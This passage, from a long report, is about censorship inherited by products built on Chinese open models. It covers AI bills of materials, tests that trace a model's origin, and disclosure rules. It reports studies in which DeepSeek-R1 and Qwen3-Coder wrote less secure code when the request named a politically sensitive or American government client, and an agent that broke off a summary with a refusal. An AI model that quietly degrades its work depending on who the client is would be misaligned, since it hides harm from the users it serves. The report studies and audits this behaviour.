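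With 190 applications per client, Hirundo's 11-point gap is at best a little over two standard errors. Hirundo may also have exaggerated the gap by choosing its most promising task.

Hirundo's new finding is that the gaps largely disappeared after it retrained the weights. Luria presents the study as the first proof that such a weakness is in a model's weights, but CrowdStrike had already run R1's released weights without DeepSeek's filters.

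### Attempts to repeat the results

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes several attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result, none of which worked. The closest replication used two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five runs of each, and gersonkroiz reports no noticeable difference.

This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, the standard error of a difference would be about 6 points at CrowdStrike's rates, so an 8-point effect could easily go undetected. In one of the experiments, the judge rated 85 percent of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The team also had no security background, and CrowdStrike had left out many of the details needed to repeat the experiment exactly.

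In May 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen ran a related test on newer models for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It asked four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 for the same software, with and without a statement that the client was an American government agency. When the statement was included, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 5 percent and the other by 20 percent. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's improved by 18 percent.

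These are relative changes in a score that Booz Allen devised, so they don't show what share of programs were vulnerable. The samples are also small. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 runs, but refusals left only 1,016 to score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 client descriptions, those runs would come to about 7.5 per combination, although the company repeated key tests up to 15 times.

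Booz Allen also reports refusals inconsistently. The appendix states that every Chinese model refused the China-related government tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows much lower rates. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives the chart's rates by model: 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 for Qwen3-Coder, 32 for Kimi, 8 for DeepSeek and 2 for Claude.

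All three companies have a commercial interest in their findings. CrowdStrike sells security products, Hirundo sells repaired models and Booz Allen sells AI evaluation. However, they reached similar conclusions with different methods, and the two that tested Qwen3-Coder both found that it wrote weaker code for American government or defence clients. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than any of the exact sizes they reported.

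None of the companies has evidence that a developer planted the flaws. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, which then makes its code worse. The effect may extend beyond subjects that are taboo in China. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier CrowdStrike results in which code for Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. R1 may write worse code for any client it has learned to associate with bad things, though this would hardly explain Qwen's weaker code for an American defence contractor.

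Not every irrelevant detail about a person seems to weaken a model's code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied how requests to GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 described the user's demographics, and found no systematic effect on security. A scanner flagged 916 problems in 16,117 answers from GPT-OSS, nearly all of them minor. But the requests did not name political clients, so the study is only a loose control. A better control would put Hirundo's exact requests to an American model of similar size.

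Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer, wrote equally secure code with and without the American government client, and had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models. It also refused about a third of the China-related tasks, which included a secure messaging application for Uyghurs abroad. If Cursor's training left Kimi's behaviour intact, these results suggest that a Composer user would be more likely to get an open refusal than code with a hidden flaw.

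### Evidence about the products themselves

Nobody seems to have published an audit of how Cursor, Airbnb's agent or DoorDash's tools handle political questions, so the evidence comes from tests of models rather than of these products. The closest thing to an audit of a commercial product is Colville and colleagues' questioning of the Malaysian chatbot NurAI, which produced revealing examples but did not measure how often such answers occur.

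Tests of a model may not show how a product built on it will behave. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to DeepSeek-R1, to a version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service, and to a comparison group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed from the comparison group's in all ten categories, but the Amazon version's did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. A company using R1 through Amazon might therefore have had a much less restricted product than tests of R1 would suggest. The host's instructions or prompt format could explain the difference.

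Restrictions can also interrupt tasks that a list of political questions would not cover. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experimental AI agent that failed while summarizing research by Rager and colleagues on DeepSeek's censorship. Partway through a sentence about their method, the agent switched to Chinese, declined to answer and stopped with an unknown error. A similar failure during a long task could leave the user with an incomplete report and no explanation.

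Outsiders could test Airbnb's agent by asking, in several languages, for the same help with a booking in Taipei and one in Osaka, then comparing the replies. The agent uses 13 models, and a single answer may not come from Qwen, so they would need many attempts. To test Composer, they could ask it to build the same web application for a Uyghur group and for a football club, then attack both applications as Hirundo did. Airbnb and SpaceX could run these tests more easily because they know which model handles each request and could send the same request to the upstream model.

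## Bills of materials for AI, and tests that identify a model's origin

Testing a product for inherited restrictions is much easier when the tester knows which upstream model to compare it with. Customers learned that Composer 2 came from Kimi only because Cursor had left a model name in its traffic. A list of components published by the product's maker would be more dependable. If the maker won't publish one, outsiders can compare the product with candidate models and calculate whether the resemblance is likely to be chance.

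### What a software bill of materials is for

Most programs contain code from other developers, who have in turn used code from others. When someone finds a fault in a small library, every company that runs software needs to know which of its programs contain it, often several layers down. In 2024, an anonymous contributor turned out to have hidden malicious code in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. A company without an inventory of its software components would have had to search its machines for the tool.

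A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. The current international guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners from 13 other countries. Under this guidance, the entry for each component should include its producer, name, version, licence, identifiers, dependencies and hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

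A bill of materials has to be complete to be useful. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a newly discovered fault does not affect a product if the faulty component is not on the list. When information is missing, whoever writes the list should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

Models fit this scheme awkwardly. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter needs the upstream model's weights, so the upstream model counts as a dependency. A fully fine-tuned model runs without the original file, so a literal reading of the definition could leave the original out. In a footnote, CISA asks authors to list copied code as a dependency, which suggests a broader reading, but the footnote concerns code, not weights. The guidance adds no elements for AI and refers readers to a separate G7 document.

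### The G7 elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published that document, *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, in May 2026. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters, which cover the record itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. All are voluntary. Thirteen of the elements describe models:

| Element | What the maker records |
|---|---|
| Name, identifier, version, timestamp | Which model it is, and when it last changed |
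| Producer | The companies that pretrained, post-trained or fine-tuned it |
| Description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage |
| Hash value, hash algorithm | A code calculated from the model file, and the method used |
| Properties | Architecture, size and similar details |
| Input-output properties | Types of input and output, context length, tokenizer |
| Training properties | The training techniques, usually as a link to documentation |
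| Licence | The terms of use, and whether weights or data are open |
| External references | Model cards, research papers and other documents |

Lineage is the most important item for tracing inherited censorship, but it has no element of its own. A maker can include it in the description, along with the model's weaknesses and intended uses. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group specifies that lineage includes models used for fine-tuning or distillation. But if each maker describes lineage in its own words, a program cannot reliably find every product built on Qwen. A separate element, in the cluster about the record itself, partly makes up for this because authors should use it to show when one piece of software is "largely derived" from another.

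The producer element is more helpful. CISA allows only one producer for each component, while the G7 document allows several. Under the G7 document, a Japanese derivative of Qwen could list both Alibaba and the Japanese company, although the names alone would not show what each company did.

Some evidence of a model's origin belongs in the other clusters. The dataset elements include how synthetic data were made, so a company could disclose there that DeepSeek had written its training examples. The system elements cover the models in a product and the outside APIs it uses, so a wrapper's upstream model should appear among them.

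The document has critics. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, object that elements nobody has to supply cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some of them too open-ended, such as the list of security controls. (They count 48 elements, two fewer than the document contains.)

Their own shorter list has a separate field for lineage. It also lists a model's supplier, which provided it to the builder, separately from its origin, the organisation that created it. This would help with a product that gets DeepSeek-R1 through Amazon, since a record showing only the supplier would make the model look American.

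Friedman and Leiserson expect lineage to be hard to document after extensive retraining, or when someone has merged several models. They also note that many of the largest commercial developers treat lineage and training data as trade secrets. They would still keep these fields in the bill of materials and have makers mark the gaps, in the hope that visible gaps will put pressure on suppliers.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX record descent

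The G7 document does not prescribe a file format. Most SBOMs use either SPDX, a project of the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP.

SPDX 3.0 records facts as short statements that link two items. Its *RelationshipType* includes "trainedOn" for training data, "testedOn" for test data, and "descendantOf", which lets a builder state that its model descends from Qwen3-8B. The definition of "descendantOf" does not distinguish between fine-tuning, compression and distillation, although these differ greatly in how much of the original model's behaviour they preserve.

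Builders don't have to use "descendantOf". SPDX's *AI* requires a conforming record to contain only two statements about each AI package, both about its licence. A company could therefore publish a valid SPDX record for a derivative of Qwen without mentioning Qwen.

Builders may also record a model's lineage in different fields. Model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, have a field called "finetuned_from". nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to converting these cards, maps this field to a general SPDX field for information about training, so a search for "descendantOf" statements would miss a lineage recorded there.

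In CycloneDX, a model's record can include a "pedigree" section that lists its ancestors and any known descendants. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends using it to record fine-tuning, adapters, compression, pruning and conversion between file formats. Each ancestor is a full entry with its own identifier and can have its own bill of materials, so a reader can trace the model's ancestry. Pedigree can also cover a variant whose exact relation to another component is unknown, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*. That would suit a builder who suspects that a model came from Qwen but cannot confirm it.

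The CycloneDX guide illustrates pedigree with a version of Llama 3.2 released by the company Unsloth, listing Meta's original model as its ancestor. The identifier for Meta's model has no version code, although the guide's examples for Qwen-7B include one. Such an omission could matter for censorship, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

A valid record can also be wrong. In another example, the guide gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a general knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should contain the score but doesn't. Software that checks only whether the right fields are present would accept this record.

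### An example: a support chatbot

Suppose a Malaysian airline has a customer support chatbot. The airline fine-tuned its model from one made by a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur, which had trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B further on Malay text. Apart from Qwen3-8B, everything in this example is invented. The complete record would contain these links:

| Layer | Component | Producer | Recorded link |
|---|---|---|---|
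| Application | Support Chat 4.2 | The airline | Contains Support-8B |
| Company fine-tune | Support-8B | The airline | Descends from Regional-8B |
| Regional derivative | Regional-8B | The laboratory | Descends from Qwen3-8B |
| Upstream model | Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | None needed here |

Suppose researchers report that Qwen3-8B gives false answers about Taiwan in Malay. Anyone with the record can start at Qwen3-8B and follow the links down to Support Chat 4.2. The airline then knows to test its chatbot on Taiwan and which model to compare it with. Another company that uses Regional-8B can do the same without having heard of the airline.

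If the laboratory leaves out its model's link to Qwen3-8B, the search finds nothing. The airline may then tell its customers in good faith that the chatbot uses a Malaysian model. The model's hash cannot reveal the mistake, because fine-tuning changes the weights and any change produces an unrelated hash. An engineer might recognize Qwen from the model's size and tokenizer, but an automatic search for the name would not. If the laboratory had marked the ancestor as withheld, the airline would at least know that the search was inconclusive.

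Long chains are especially fragile. If companies record each link correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three links will be present in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73 percent of cases.

Even a complete record would not show whether the chatbot censors its answers. In ordinary software, a program that includes a faulty version of a library normally contains the faulty code, even if it never uses it. But further training may have removed a restriction that was in Qwen3-8B. Accurate records of descent would not have distinguished the Japanese derivatives of Qwen that refused nothing from the one that often refused or hedged.

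The airline could fill this gap by attaching test results. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes a sample record for a speech model, with an error rate of 3.2 percent, a confidence interval and a label showing that the rate applies to general English. The airline could use the same fields to report that Support-8B censored its answers to 9 of 100 Malay questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16 percent. In SPDX, it could use "testedOn" to link the model to the questions and "hasEvidence" to link it to the full report.

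The airline should attach the questions and scoring rules to such a figure, and state who ran the test and whether the model had a system prompt. The result applies only to Support-8B, so the airline can't simply copy it to Regional-8B or to the finished chatbot. The standards don't call for any of this. The G7 performance elements, for instance, cover security and matters such as uptime. The closest fit in the G7 document is a model's known limitations, where a maker could choose to mention political restrictions.

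### Changes that a component list can miss

If the airline adds an instruction to avoid politics to its chatbot's system prompt, customers would notice the difference, but the model's name, ancestors and hash would stay the same. The G7 document has no element for system prompts. CycloneDX can record a model's chat template, but this mainly sets the format of a conversation. A careful maker could list the prompt as a separate file and use the SPDX relationship "configures" to link it to the model. CISA allows, but does not require, authors to list configuration files that affect security.

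The G7 document includes input and output filters among its examples of security controls. But an entry reading "output filter" would not show whether the filter blocks stolen passwords or questions about Tiananmen. If the airline rents its model from a cloud company, it may not know what that company blocks either.

An SBOM can also go out of date between releases. CISA asks for a new one with each version of the software, but a host can replace a model, compress its weights or change a filter without the airline releasing anything. The agency acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that a constant stream of SBOMs could overwhelm both sides, and suggests letting customers request current data through an API. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AI bill of materials cannot fully capture how a system behaves at a particular moment, especially if it uses outside tools and data. For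 example, a list of models would not show that NurAI relied on Indonesian newspapers for an answer about human rights.

Signed records could catch some of these changes. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose an AI bill of materials in which makers cryptographically sign the data, code, configuration and weights, so that a later check would expose any unauthorised change. They argue that model cards are self-reported, and that the existing bill-of-materials formats SPDX and CycloneDX don't securely tie a model's weights to the data and code behind them. If the airline's system prompt were part of the signed configuration, nobody could secretly edit it on a server that ran these checks.

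However, a signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The laboratory could sign a record that omits Qwen3-8B, and the signature would still be valid. To catch that omission, someone has to examine the model itself.

### Comparing downloadable weights

If the weights of both models can be downloaded, a tester can compare them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for whether two models began from separate random starting weights, which would mean that neither descends from the other.

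The method relies on the fact that the order of units within a neural network's layers is arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of units that do small calculations, and swapping unit 12 with unit 700, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. Unit 12 in one model therefore has no special relationship to unit 12 in a model trained separately. But if one model descends from the other, the two units started out identical and usually still resemble each other after fine-tuning.

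To use this, the tester adds up the similarity between units in the same position:

T = Σᵢ similarity(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of unit i in the two models. The tester then shuffles the units of one model at random many times and recalculates T each time. With M shuffles, the probability of getting such a high similarity by chance is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least T) ÷ (M + 1)

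Suppose the average similarity between Regional-8B and Qwen3-8B is 0.31, and none of 999 shuffles scores above 0.02. Then the p-value is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001. This p-value is exact if the starting weights were random and training treated all units alike, because every order of the units was then equally likely.

Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this type to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, although 21 models are a small sample of those on Hugging Face.

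A company that wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the simple version of the test by reordering the model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test, which matches units that respond alike to the same text. It does this separately for two parts of a layer and checks whether the matches agree. In related models they should agree, whatever order the units are in. This test does not give exact probabilities, but in their experiments it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

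A positive result does not show which model came first. Two companies that both built on Qwen3-8B would also have related models, even if neither had copied the other. Release dates and a comparison with Qwen3-8B itself can help.

Distillation is harder to detect this way because the student model doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. For the 70B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the test would probably identify Llama as the ancestor but miss DeepSeek's part in the model's censorship.

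### Comparing answers from a product

Outsiders cannot download the weights of Composer or NurAI. The simplest way to identify the underlying model is to ask the product what it is, but the answer is unreliable because a distilled model may give its teacher's name.

A better approach is to give the same prompts to the product, a candidate upstream model and several unrelated models that serve as controls. Agreement between the product and the candidate is weak evidence on its own, because all capable models will complete "The capital of France is" in the same way. The test therefore checks whether the product agrees with the candidate more often than with any of the controls.

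Suppose the tester uses n prompts and compares only the next word of each answer. Let p₁ be the share of prompts on which the product matches the candidate, p₂ the share on which it matches a control, and p̄ the average of the two. The test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n)

If the airline's chatbot matches Qwen3-8B on 620 of 1,000 prompts and its closest control on 540, then p̄ is 0.58 and

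z = 0.08 ÷ √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.6

Chance would produce a gap this large in the candidate's favour about 15 times in 100,000. With ten controls, the tester should multiply that probability by ten to allow for the extra comparisons, which still leaves only 0.15 percent. (The formula is approximate, because both comparisons use the same prompts.)

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of this kind and evaluates it on more than 600 models. The test found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi or DeepSeek-R1.

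How often a match is correct also depends on how common derivatives are among the products tested. A test might find 85 percent of Qwen derivatives and wrongly flag 5 percent of other products. If 500 of 1,000 products are Qwen derivatives, it flags 425 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 94 percent of its matches are correct. If only 40 are, it flags 34 correctly and 48 wrongly, so most of its matches are false. A regulator that screened every chatbot on the market would need to confirm each match by other means.

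If Qwen3-8B is the only candidate that writes good Malay, the airline chatbot's answers may match its answers most often for that reason alone. The controls should therefore include unrelated models with similar training in Malay, and ideally some derivatives of other upstream models.

The model behind a commercial chatbot is harder to identify, because the chatbot usually returns whole replies with some random variation, and its system prompt affects the wording. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025) designed *LLMmap* for such applications. It sends a few carefully chosen questions and passes the replies to a classifier trained on known models' answers. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy. But a model that a company has fine-tuned would not be among those 42, and a classifier may match it to the wrong related model.

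Upstream developers can also test whether a model derives from theirs if they recorded the order of their model's training text. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether how well a suspect model predicts each passage is related to the order in which the upstream model was trained on it. An unrelated model should not show this pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Outsiders can use the method on these two families because their developers published the training data and its order. Alibaba has not done so for Qwen, so only Alibaba could use the method to identify models built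 on it.

### Checking whether a host serves the stated model

Similar comparisons can detect some of the changes that a component list misses. A tester who has collected several replies to each prompt from the host and from the downloaded weights (the reference) can measure the difference as

D = (average similarity among the host's replies) + (average similarity among the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

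If the two versions behave alike, D should be close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.45, D is 0.32. The tester can then shuffle the replies between the two sets to see how often chance gives a value that high.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) used a measure of this kind to check 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights. In trials with deliberately altered models, the test typically caught an alteration 77 percent of the time with about ten replies per prompt. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a hidden instruction or a different model. It would also miss a filter that blocks only political questions unless the tester included some.

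### What weakens each test

| Test | Further training | Distillation | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Usually works, even after some layers are retrained | Finds the student's starting model, not its teacher | Impossible if the maker won't share the weights |
| Comparing next words | Agreement falls as training changes the answers | May point to the teacher, the starting model or neither | A hidden prompt lowers agreement, and the interface may not allow the test |
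| *LLMmap*'s questions | May confuse a derivative with another model | May confuse the student with its teacher | Suited to this case, though filters can interfere |
| Training order | Later training can weaken the pattern | Probably fails, since the student did not see the teacher's training text | Needs word probabilities or a large amount of output |

(Some of the entries on distillation follow from how the tests work, not from published trials.)

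All of these tests are harder to apply to a product that uses several models, as Airbnb's agent does, because averaging the answers could hide the match with Qwen. Sorting the replies by task first would help, since a company is likely to send the same kind of request to the same model.

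## Disclosure rules and whether they would help

Outsiders would less often need to test which model a product is built on if companies had to name it. Most companies do not have to. In the European Union, companies must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model is answering. A company that retrains another developer's model very heavily may have to name the original publicly, and some licences require companies to credit the model they build on. The United States has no general federal rule on this, although Congress and the administration were considering several in late 2026.

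### The EU's AI Act

Colville and colleagues argue that under the Act, Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot "without awareness of their provenance". Whether that is right depends on the duties of each company in the chain.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, such as Alibaba. They must write technical documentation for regulators, give builders enough information to understand the model's abilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training data. A model's refusal to answer questions about Tiananmen is arguably a limitation that providers should disclose to builders. But providers who release a model's weights under an open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

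A builder who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND calculations, so if the model stays the same size,

modification ÷ original ≈ 6ND(new) ÷ 6ND(original) = D(new) ÷ D(original)

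Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so someone retraining the 7B version would reach the threshold at about 6 trillion tokens. Even a large project, such as continuing the pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Malay text, would use about 0.6 percent of the original compute.

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare example of a modified model that exceeds the threshold. By Cursor's account, the Kimi base took a quarter of the total compute, so Cursor's own training took three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, and if the Commission regards a coding model as general-purpose, Cursor must publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template for this summary has a field for the name of the model that the company modified.

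Chatbot operators come under Article 50, which was due to take effect in August 2026. It requires them to make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It does not require them to name the model or its country of origin. (The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, call for a technical file describing any pretrained models from other companies, but that file is for regulators.)

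Colville and colleagues are therefore right about wrappers and nearly all fine-tuned chatbots, but not about the most heavily retrained models. The threshold also works poorly for tracing censorship, because light training is the least likely to change a model's political answers. A company that runs DeepSeek-R1 unchanged does not have to mention DeepSeek to its users, while a company that has replaced much of the model's behaviour may have to.

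### Credit clauses in licences

Colville and colleagues also point out that the loose licences of Chinese models let companies avoid disclosing what they use. Most Qwen models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence. Both require anyone who distributes copies of the model to include the licence and keep the copyright notices. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sends customers only the answers is not distributing copies, so it does not have to give them any notice.

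Kimi K2.5 has a stricter licence, which is the MIT licence with one extra condition. A commercial product built on the model or a derivative must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its revenue had passed $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. Under the standard licence, Composer 2 would therefore have had to display the Kimi name to users.

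But Moonshot described Cursor's use as part of an authorised commercial partnership, and a private agreement can replace the public terms. Such agreements may become more common. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separately. A customer who sees no credit on the screen can't tell whether the product doesn't use Kimi, falls below the threshold or is covered by a private agreement.

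Some other developers ask for credit regardless of the product's size. The licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires anyone who releases a model trained from it to write "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. Meta's recent licences require "Built with Llama", and the name of any model trained from Llama must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek called its 70B student DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which does not follow the naming rule. Meta may have agreed to this or may not have cared. Only the developer can enforce such a clause, and its interest is in getting credit rather than warning the public about censorship.

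### The House inquiry

On 29 April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened an inquiry with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. Censorship was one of their reasons. In the select committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar complained that the models "are trained by China's censorship regime". In the letter to Airbnb, the chairmen warned that American developers "may be unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

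The letter asked Airbnb for something close to a bill of materials: the name, version and developer of every Chinese model it used or was testing, what each one did, and whether Airbnb ran it on its own servers or reached it through an API or another host. It also asked for security evaluations, comparisons with other models and any checks for backdoors. None of the eight requests specifically mentioned tests of political answers, even though the letter listed manipulated and suppressed information as the first of its three risks.

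The letter also relied heavily on nationality. It cited CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek wrote weaker code after politically sensitive prompts, then argued that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because its developer, Alibaba, is subject to the same Chinese rules. Later tests found weaknesses in a Qwen coding model, but they differed in kind and size from DeepSeek's, and Booz Allen found no such effect in Kimi K2.5.

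In July the chairmen extended the inquiry to DoorDash and took a milder tone. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledged that companies had practical reasons for choosing Chinese models, including price and customisation, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

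The inquiry ended with the report of 20 November, which gave customers new details. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so a search of their contracts and invoices would not have revealed that they used these models.

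The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on these models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen intend the bill of materials to help buyers identify the models behind a product. None of the recommendations is binding. The companies answered to Congress, but no rule requires them or anyone else to keep the public informed as their models change.

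### The plan for public notices

Two days before the report came out, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed it, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of the story. The rule was meant to discourage use of the models through a "name and shame" campaign, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

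Moolenaar welcomed the news and said risks remained even when companies ran Chinese models on their own infrastructure. Airbnb replied that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected", which does not address political restrictions in the models themselves. The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests".

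Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Reuters, also uses Qwen, but it is based in Canada, so a rule for American companies might not cover it. A spokesperson told the news agency that the company had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. A notice saying only that Thomson Reuters uses Chinese AI would leave out this retraining. Readers would also need test results to judge the retraining, and the company's description includes none.

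The plan, as Reuters describes it, concerns companies. Reuters had found in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. A rule that covered only companies would not have required the site to disclose this to its users, even though people reading about government policy have more reason to worry about political slant than people changing a holiday booking.

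### Bills in Congress

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Whether the bill would help trace inherited censorship depends on which companies it covers. A rule for developers of large models would apply to OpenAI but not to a start-up that puts its own name on Qwen.

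Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A public warning about Qwen would help a builder choosing a model, but it would do little for the builder's customers, who may not know they are using Qwen.

Two other proposals would restrict which models the government can buy or use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on models from "foreign entities of concern". A provision in the Senate's annual defence bill would ban models from ten named Chinese companies, and any derivatives of those models, at the Department of Defense. Companies that sell software to the government would then need to know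 which models theirs were built on, even if the law didn't make them publish it.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| House report | Recommends a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials | Published 20 November; not binding |
| Website notices | Make companies post their use of Chinese models | Under discussion on 18 November |
| Senate disclosure bill | Have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies | Announced 24 September |
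| Open-model bill | Promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress in early September |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal purchases of software built on restricted models | Introduced 1 October; not law by mid-October |
| Defence bill, section 1651 | Bar ten companies' models and their derivatives from the Department of Defense | In the Senate's proposed bill; not law by mid-October |

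The defence bill has the most careful definition of a derivative. It covers any model whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This would include a renamed copy of Qwen, but "substantially" is open to interpretation in other cases. CTGT's finance model, for example, was an American model trained on answers it wrote itself after short hints from DeepSeek. It showed no sign of DeepSeek's censorship, yet a strict official might count it as a derivative. A version of Llama 2 trained on news scripted by the Chinese state would not count, because no restricted model was involved, even though that training made its answers much more favourable to Beijing.

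### What disclosure could achieve

A disclosure rule can serve several purposes, and a rule that suits one may be nearly useless for another.

Disclosure can help users choose only if they see it before they rely on the product and have a realistic alternative. Someone picking a chatbot to explain world affairs meets both conditions. An Airbnb guest with a booking problem has to use whatever assistant Airbnb provides, and is unlikely to leave the platform because of the underlying model if the assistant handles refunds well. Knowing the model's name may also not help users much in predicting its answers. A Malaysian who learned that NurAI runs on DeepSeek might expect evasive answers about Taiwan, but probably not a religious argument against calling Xi Jinping a dictator.

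Knowing the name of the base model is more useful to buyers who can run tests. A bank or government department that knows its supplier started from Qwen3-8B can download that model and ask both it and the supplier's product the same questions. It can also check published audits to see which subjects and languages caused problems. The buyer needs the exact version, because "Qwen" alone covers both Qwen2.5 and the more restricted Qwen3.

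Tracing a newly discovered fault requires even more detail, as it does with ordinary software. Suppose researchers confirm that one Chinese coding model writes insecure software for Uyghur groups. DoorDash uses 25 Chinese model families, so a record of which versions it uses, and for what, would show whether the finding affected it, but a notice saying only that it uses Chinese AI would not. Knowing how hard each model is to replace would also help. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its work to other models almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months.

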